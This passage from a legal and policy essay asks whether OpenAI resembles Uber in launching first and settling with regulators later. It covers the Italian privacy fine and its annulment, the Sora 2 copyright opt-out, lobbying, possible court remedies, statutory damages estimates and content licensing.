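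The finding was narrower than the 2023 order might suggest. The authority did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on scraped personal data. It left that question to the Irish regulator, which had become responsible for OpenAI's continuing conduct in February 2024. It found that OpenAI had broken the law through gross negligence rather than on purpose, and said a company could not excuse itself by claiming that it had not expected its product to succeed. But it also concluded that the violations had given OpenAI a competitive advantage, which is close to what critics say about Uber.

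On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of that country. OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish regulator recognized it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that a pending case must move to the new lead regulator whether or not the violations are over. The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It also released the guarantee OpenAI had lodged for the full amount of the fine.

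Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish regulator will take up the allegations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an account by an Italian law firm, presumes that it will. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can, because Ireland had no connection with OpenAI's conduct when it happened. If it cannot, a company could launch across Europe, open a subsidiary before any regulator reached a decision, and never answer for the launch. That would be a serious gap in the law, but there is little evidence that OpenAI planned to use it, since the company was already setting up the subsidiary when the Italian investigation began. The annulment appears to be the latest ruling, as the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026)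 showed no later step as of November 2026.

The Italian case involved both disputed law and clear rules. It was disputed, and partly still is, whether a company may scrape personal data for training on the basis of legitimate interest. But the duties to identify a legal basis and to inform people were clear, and OpenAI seems to have breached them unless its argument about timing was right. OpenAI resembled Uber most at the launch and less once the regulator stepped in. It stopped when the Garante ordered it to and negotiated its return, whereas Uber had reportedly ignored a similar order in its first city.

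### Sora 2

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with an app that showed users a feed of short AI-generated clips. By then the company had a large legal department and was defending numerous copyright suits, so it could no longer say that it was a research company surprised by its own success. Film studios and other copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want people to make videos with their characters. The app soon reached the top of Apple's download charts, and users filled it with familiar cartoon characters.

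Real people's likenesses were supposed to be opt-in, but according to Keegan's *Hollywood talent agencies were blindsided by OpenAI’s Sora*, OpenAI executives reportedly told agency heads that each client would have to opt out individually. They had neither a streamlined process nor dedicated staff for the requests, according to the article. One agency executive called the company "purposely misleading". Chang maintained that OpenAI had consulted rights holders before and after the release.

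The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, said preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the studios'. Some studios had recently sued other AI image and video companies, so a lawsuit against OpenAI was a credible threat. Three days after the launch, Altman announced that OpenAI would move to an opt-in system for characters.

Copyright law already protected distinctive characters as well as whole films, and an owner does not lose that protection by failing to object. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the videos people made of cartoon characters would infringe copyright. It was unclear whether OpenAI or its users would be liable, and some clips might have qualified as parody. American law shields websites that merely host their users' uploads if they remove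 infringing material when an owner complains, which is a kind of opt-out. But Sora generated the videos itself, so OpenAI would have struggled to claim the same protection. The launch therefore falls between the disputed category and clear breach, and is nearer to breach than either ChatGPT's release or training on openly available text.

It is also the closest of the three cases to Uber's conduct, since OpenAI knew the rule, launched anyway and left the owners to object. But the law professor Edward Lee thinks the aim was publicity. *Furor over Sora “opt out” for copyright owners* (2025), his post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, compares the launch with two earlier ones. One was a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, and the other was an image generator that OpenAI promoted with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Each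 caused an uproar and got enormous coverage. Chang denied that Sora's launch was a stunt and said he would not have run one that way. The pattern is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of intent, and the three launches were not legally alike, because copyright does not protect an animation style.

In December 2025 Disney, one of the biggest copyright owners, agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, although no court or regulator had ordered it to. Uber kept its service running through years of legal disputes because that service was the whole company. OpenAI could give up the opt-out within three days and Sora within six months and still have ChatGPT.

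## Can an AI company become too big to ban?

Barry and Pollman used "too big to ban" for companies whose customers would punish a politician for acting against the company. Critics who apply the phrase to AI make three predictions: voters would not accept a ban, governments would protect the industry for their own reasons, and a court that found infringement would still let the models keep running. Some of these predictions could be right and others wrong, because a company may be safe from legislators and still lose in court.

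### Users and voters

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that September. Uber had 2 million members in New York when the city backed down in 2015. OpenAI can reach its users as easily as Uber could, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, has run this kind of campaign before. He led Airbnb's fight against Proposition F and later set up Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 and took over its global policy work that August, Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. OpenAI later proposed a California ballot measure on child safety to compete with a more extensive one from the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The two then agreed on a joint version.

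OpenAI's own spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, still a small fraction of Meta's $24 million. Far more money goes through Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, and raised $125 million that year. OpenAI denies any connection with the group, but Lapowsky reports that Lehane helped create it and reportedly still advises it informally. The company may well have given the group no money of its own, but the two still have close ties through Brockman and Lehane.

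The super PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for Palantir, a data company with an immigration enforcement contract. If the group had expected voters to rally to AI companies, it would presumably have campaigned on AI, just as Uber's 2015 advertisements were about Uber. New York's governor signed Bores's bill in December 2025, after rewriting it to resemble a law California had already passed.

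ChatGPT's users also have less at stake than Uber's drivers did. A ban on Uber could take away a driver's income, while most people who lost ChatGPT could switch to a rival chatbot the same day. So having a billion users probably does more to protect chatbots in general than to protect any one company.

The later history of Uber and Airbnb suggests that popularity delays regulation more than it prevents it. In August 2018 New York's council stopped issuing new licences for most ride-hailing cars for a year, and the city later extended the freeze. Uber campaigned against the cap again, but a series of suicides among drivers had changed the politics. The city also set minimum pay for drivers. But the cap let the about 80,000 cars already working for Uber and its competitors stay, so Uber kept what it had gained during the delay.

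Airbnb fared worse in New York City. The state had banned most rentals of whole apartments for under 30 days since 2011, but the city struggled to find hosts who broke the law. In September 2023 it began enforcing a rule that hosts must register, stay in the home during the visit and take no more than two guests. Booking sites could no longer process payments for unregistered hosts. Airbnb called this a de facto ban and lost a court challenge. Short-term listings fell from about 22,000 in August to fewer than 4,000 that autumn, according to Inside Airbnb, which tracks them, although many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more. The city succeeded once it enforced the law through a few platforms instead of pursuing thousands of hosts. A government would find it even easier to enforce a rule against a handful of AI developers, as Italy's order against ChatGPT showed.

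### Governments with their own reasons

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google replied in March, urging it to protect training on copyrighted work as fair use (Malay Mail, 2025). OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use such data whatever American courts decided. If American companies could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over" (Tech Edition, 2025). It also wanted a federal law that would override state AI rules and protect companies from liability if they shared what they knew with the government (TechSpot, 2025). Companies that had already trained on copyrighted work were asking the government to endorse the practice. This is the closest OpenAI has come to Barry and Pollman's definition of regulatory entrepreneurship.

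OpenAI got much of what it wanted on copyright in September 2026, when the government took its side against the *Times*, apparently its first intervention in the AI training cases. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training on written works is fair use, and that rules making AI much harder to develop would threaten national security and help foreign adversaries. It covers only training and leaves open whether a chatbot's answers may infringe copyright. A *Times* spokesperson replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work they had stolen, according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026).

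The filing is weaker protection than it looks. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026), a law professor who thinks training is fair use, calls it a huge victory for OpenAI but notes that the judge is free to ignore it. Fischer and Flynn (2026) found in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that the filing had surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The Copyright Office had endorsed the theory of market dilution in a May 2025 report, and President Trump fired its director the next day. The Justice Department also declined to invoke a stronger protection. When a company infringes copyright on the government's behalf and with its consent, federal law requires the copyright owner to sue the government instead of the company. The government states in a footnote to the filing that it does not contend this happened here.

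Congress has been less accommodating. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two weeks later Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, held a hearing titled "Too Big to Prosecute?" on the industry's use of pirated books. He asked why companies should escape penalties that an ordinary person might face for the same downloads. Lee (2025), a law professor, testified that the country's priority of leading in AI "counsels caution". He disagreed with Judge Alsup about pirated books and with Judge Chhabria about market dilution. Hawley and a Democratic colleague then introduced a bill that would let people sue developers who trained on their work without consent. Congress has not passed it, and federal prosecutors do not appear to have brought a case against an AI developer over pirated books since. Hawley's question is therefore still reasonable,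 although prosecutors rarely bring criminal copyright cases against anyone who has an arguable defence.

Britain is the best evidence that a government eager for AI investment can still retreat. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against the plan, and the House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill over it. Only 3 percent of those who answered the government's online survey supported the opt-out. In March 2026 the government told Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option. That left the existing law in place, under which copying for computer analysis requires permission unless it is for non-commercial research. The AI companies had money and ministers' sympathy, but the copyright owners were famous, organized and defending an existing law.

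The American government has more reason than the British government to protect the industry, because most of the leading developers are American. But the reason it gives is rivalry with China, which would apply as much to a promising developer with few users as to OpenAI. The government would be protecting such a company for its strategic value, and growing fast would be only one way to gain that value.

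### What a court could order

Public pressure reaches a federal judge mainly through outside briefs. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 of them on 6 November, some supporting each side. But the number of users can also be part of the legal argument. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites the company's billion users as evidence that training provides a valuable service to the public, which helps OpenAI's case under the first fair use factor.

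Barry and Pollman's best counterexamples are Napster and Aereo. Napster let people swap music files. Record companies sued it in December 1999, about six months after its launch, and the publicity helped it grow to tens of millions of users. A federal court still ordered it to block copyrighted songs, and it shut down in 2001 and went bankrupt the next year. Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers over the internet. It lobbied Congress and the communications regulator before and after it lost in the Supreme Court in 2014, but it was bankrupt within months of the ruling.

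The exception is Sony's video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling it, because people could use it for many things that did not infringe, such as recording a programme to watch later. The vote was five to four, and Barry and Pollman cite research showing that most of the justices initially leaned towards ruling against Sony. The appeals court had ruled against Sony three years earlier, but suggested that a judge might award damages or a continuing royalty if an injunction would cause great public injury. Even after finding infringement, the appeals court was willing to consider the product's popularity when choosing a remedy.

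OpenAI resembles Sony in that most uses of ChatGPT don't compete with newspapers. But Sony only sold a machine, while OpenAI made the copies itself, or at least ran the system that depended on them, and in that respect it resembles Napster.

If OpenAI loses, the publishers would still have to satisfy the *eBay* test to get an injunction. The appeals court for New York has applied that test to copyright since 2010, and it would require them to show that money cannot repair the harm. The *Times* has made this harder by licensing its articles to Amazon, because selling permission suggests that there is an acceptable price. The judge would also have discretion over whether to order destruction, which the Copyright Act allows only as part of a final judgment.

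The *Times* was itself sued for copyright infringement in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), after it and other publishers put freelance writers' articles in electronic databases without permission. The publishers warned that losing would force them to delete articles and leave gaps in the historical record. The Supreme Court ruled for the writers anyway, but said an injunction was not inevitable because the courts and the parties could arrange payment. The *Times* still removed many of the articles.

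Courts and agencies also have options short of ordering a developer to withdraw a model. A judge could order the developer to delete its stored copies, filter the model's answers, or leave the copyright owner's works out of future models. Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz* required it to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop using the nine songs. Removing particular works from a finished model is difficult, though, so an order to do so might in practice require the developer to train a new model.

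Regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. The case shows that an agency can demand a model's destruction, but Everalbum was small and agreed to the order in a settlement, so it is weak evidence of whether a judge would order the same for ChatGPT. A court would probably prefer an order that let the service continue. That likely preference is the best evidence for the "too big to ban" worry, though the same court could still order OpenAI to pay damages.

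### What OpenAI could owe

The table multiplies two counts of works by three amounts per work. The counts are the 10.8 million works in the publishers' claims and the 6.3 million that OpenAI says the publishers' experts trace to training. The amounts are the ordinary minimum for statutory damages, what Anthropic paid per book, and the maximum for wilful infringement.

| Amount per work | 10.8 million works | 6.3 million works |
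|---|---|---|
| $750 | $8.1 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $3,000 | $32.4 billion | $18.9 billion |
| $150,000 | $1.62 trillion | $945 billion |

The *Times* claims only "billions of dollars". Several rules could reduce the totals. Unregistered articles would not qualify for statutory damages, and Nieman Lab reported that most digital news publishers have not registered their archives, often because of the cost. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If OpenAI and Microsoft are jointly liable for copying the same article, the statute allows only one award for it.

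The biggest uncertainty is what counts as a work. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2025), all the parts of a compilation "constitute one work", and a newspaper issue is a compilation. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages be counted per article instead. The *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, PPC Land reports. At $750 each, damages would come to about $4.5 billion. A daily newspaper would publish about 35,000 issues in that time, or about $26 million in damages at the same rate. At the maximum for wilful infringement, the totals would be about $905 billion for the articles and $5.3 billion for the issues.

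Courts disagree about when each work in a collection qualifies for a separate award. The Ninth Circuit's *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2023) allowed one for each of 2,700 photographs in a database, because each had its own economic value. That court covers the western states, so its decision does not bind Stein. The appeals court that does bind him has allowed only one award for an album, even though buyers could purchase its songs separately, but separate awards for songs that the owner itself issued as singles. By that reasoning, the *Times* has a better claim to separate awards for articles it published individually online than for those it first sold only as part of a printed paper. Two-thirds of its articles in the case date from before 1981.

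A judge or jury also has wide discretion within the statutory range, and an award in the hundreds of billions would face a constitutional challenge as grossly excessive. No court is therefore likely to award anything close to the $1.62 trillion maximum. But a defendant facing even a small chance of a ruinous award has good reason to settle, as Anthropic did. Copyright owners can get a large payment this way without asking a judge to ban anything.

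### Licences

Developers can also reduce the risk by buying permission. Most licensing agreements are confidential, but some prices have leaked. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. The *Journal* also reported that Amazon pays the *Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. The *Times* produces about half a million works a year, so Amazon pays at most about $50 for each new work, before counting the archive. Books cost more. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year license, split equally between author and publisher.

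Signing a licence is not a legal admission that the company needed one. Oreskovic's question about whether OpenAI would have signed such deals if nobody had challenged it assumes otherwise. A company may pay to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win, and the agreements often include benefits that fair use cannot provide. The Department of Justice points out that publishers can sell access to live, paywalled or proprietary material whether or not training is fair use. OpenAI's agreements with publishers also let ChatGPT display their journalism, which raises different legal questions from training.

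The deals could still hurt developers in court. Chhabria thought it circular to count lost licence fees as harm. But in a 1994 case about a company photocopying journal articles, the appeals court for New York held that judges may count those fees where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop. Each deal makes it easier for the publishers to show that such a market exists. Sag answers that these deals cover a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs. Licensing may work for millions of rights, as it does for songs, but he thinks it will not scale to billions.

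The Department of Justice adds that only the largest companies could afford the fees, so requiring licences would leave the market to a few of them. O'Reilly had the same worry about settlements. The argument is strongest against the companies that trained first, because they built products and raised capital before anyone charged them and can now pay prices that a newcomer cannot. If courts required licences from now on, the early copying would have given these companies a lasting advantage.

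But free training does not guarantee competition either. Developers also need expensive computing power, and Ross shut down under the cost of litigation years before any court ruled on its fair use defence. A collecting society, which licenses many owners' works together, could charge a percentage of revenue, so that a start-up would pay little until it earned something. The government has not ruled this out. Fischer and Flynn report that Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, one of the publishers suing OpenAI, called the government's argument muddled because it objects to the burden of licensing in its filing but takes no position on whether licensing is feasible. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House suggested considering collective licensing but left it to others to decide when a developer needs a licence.
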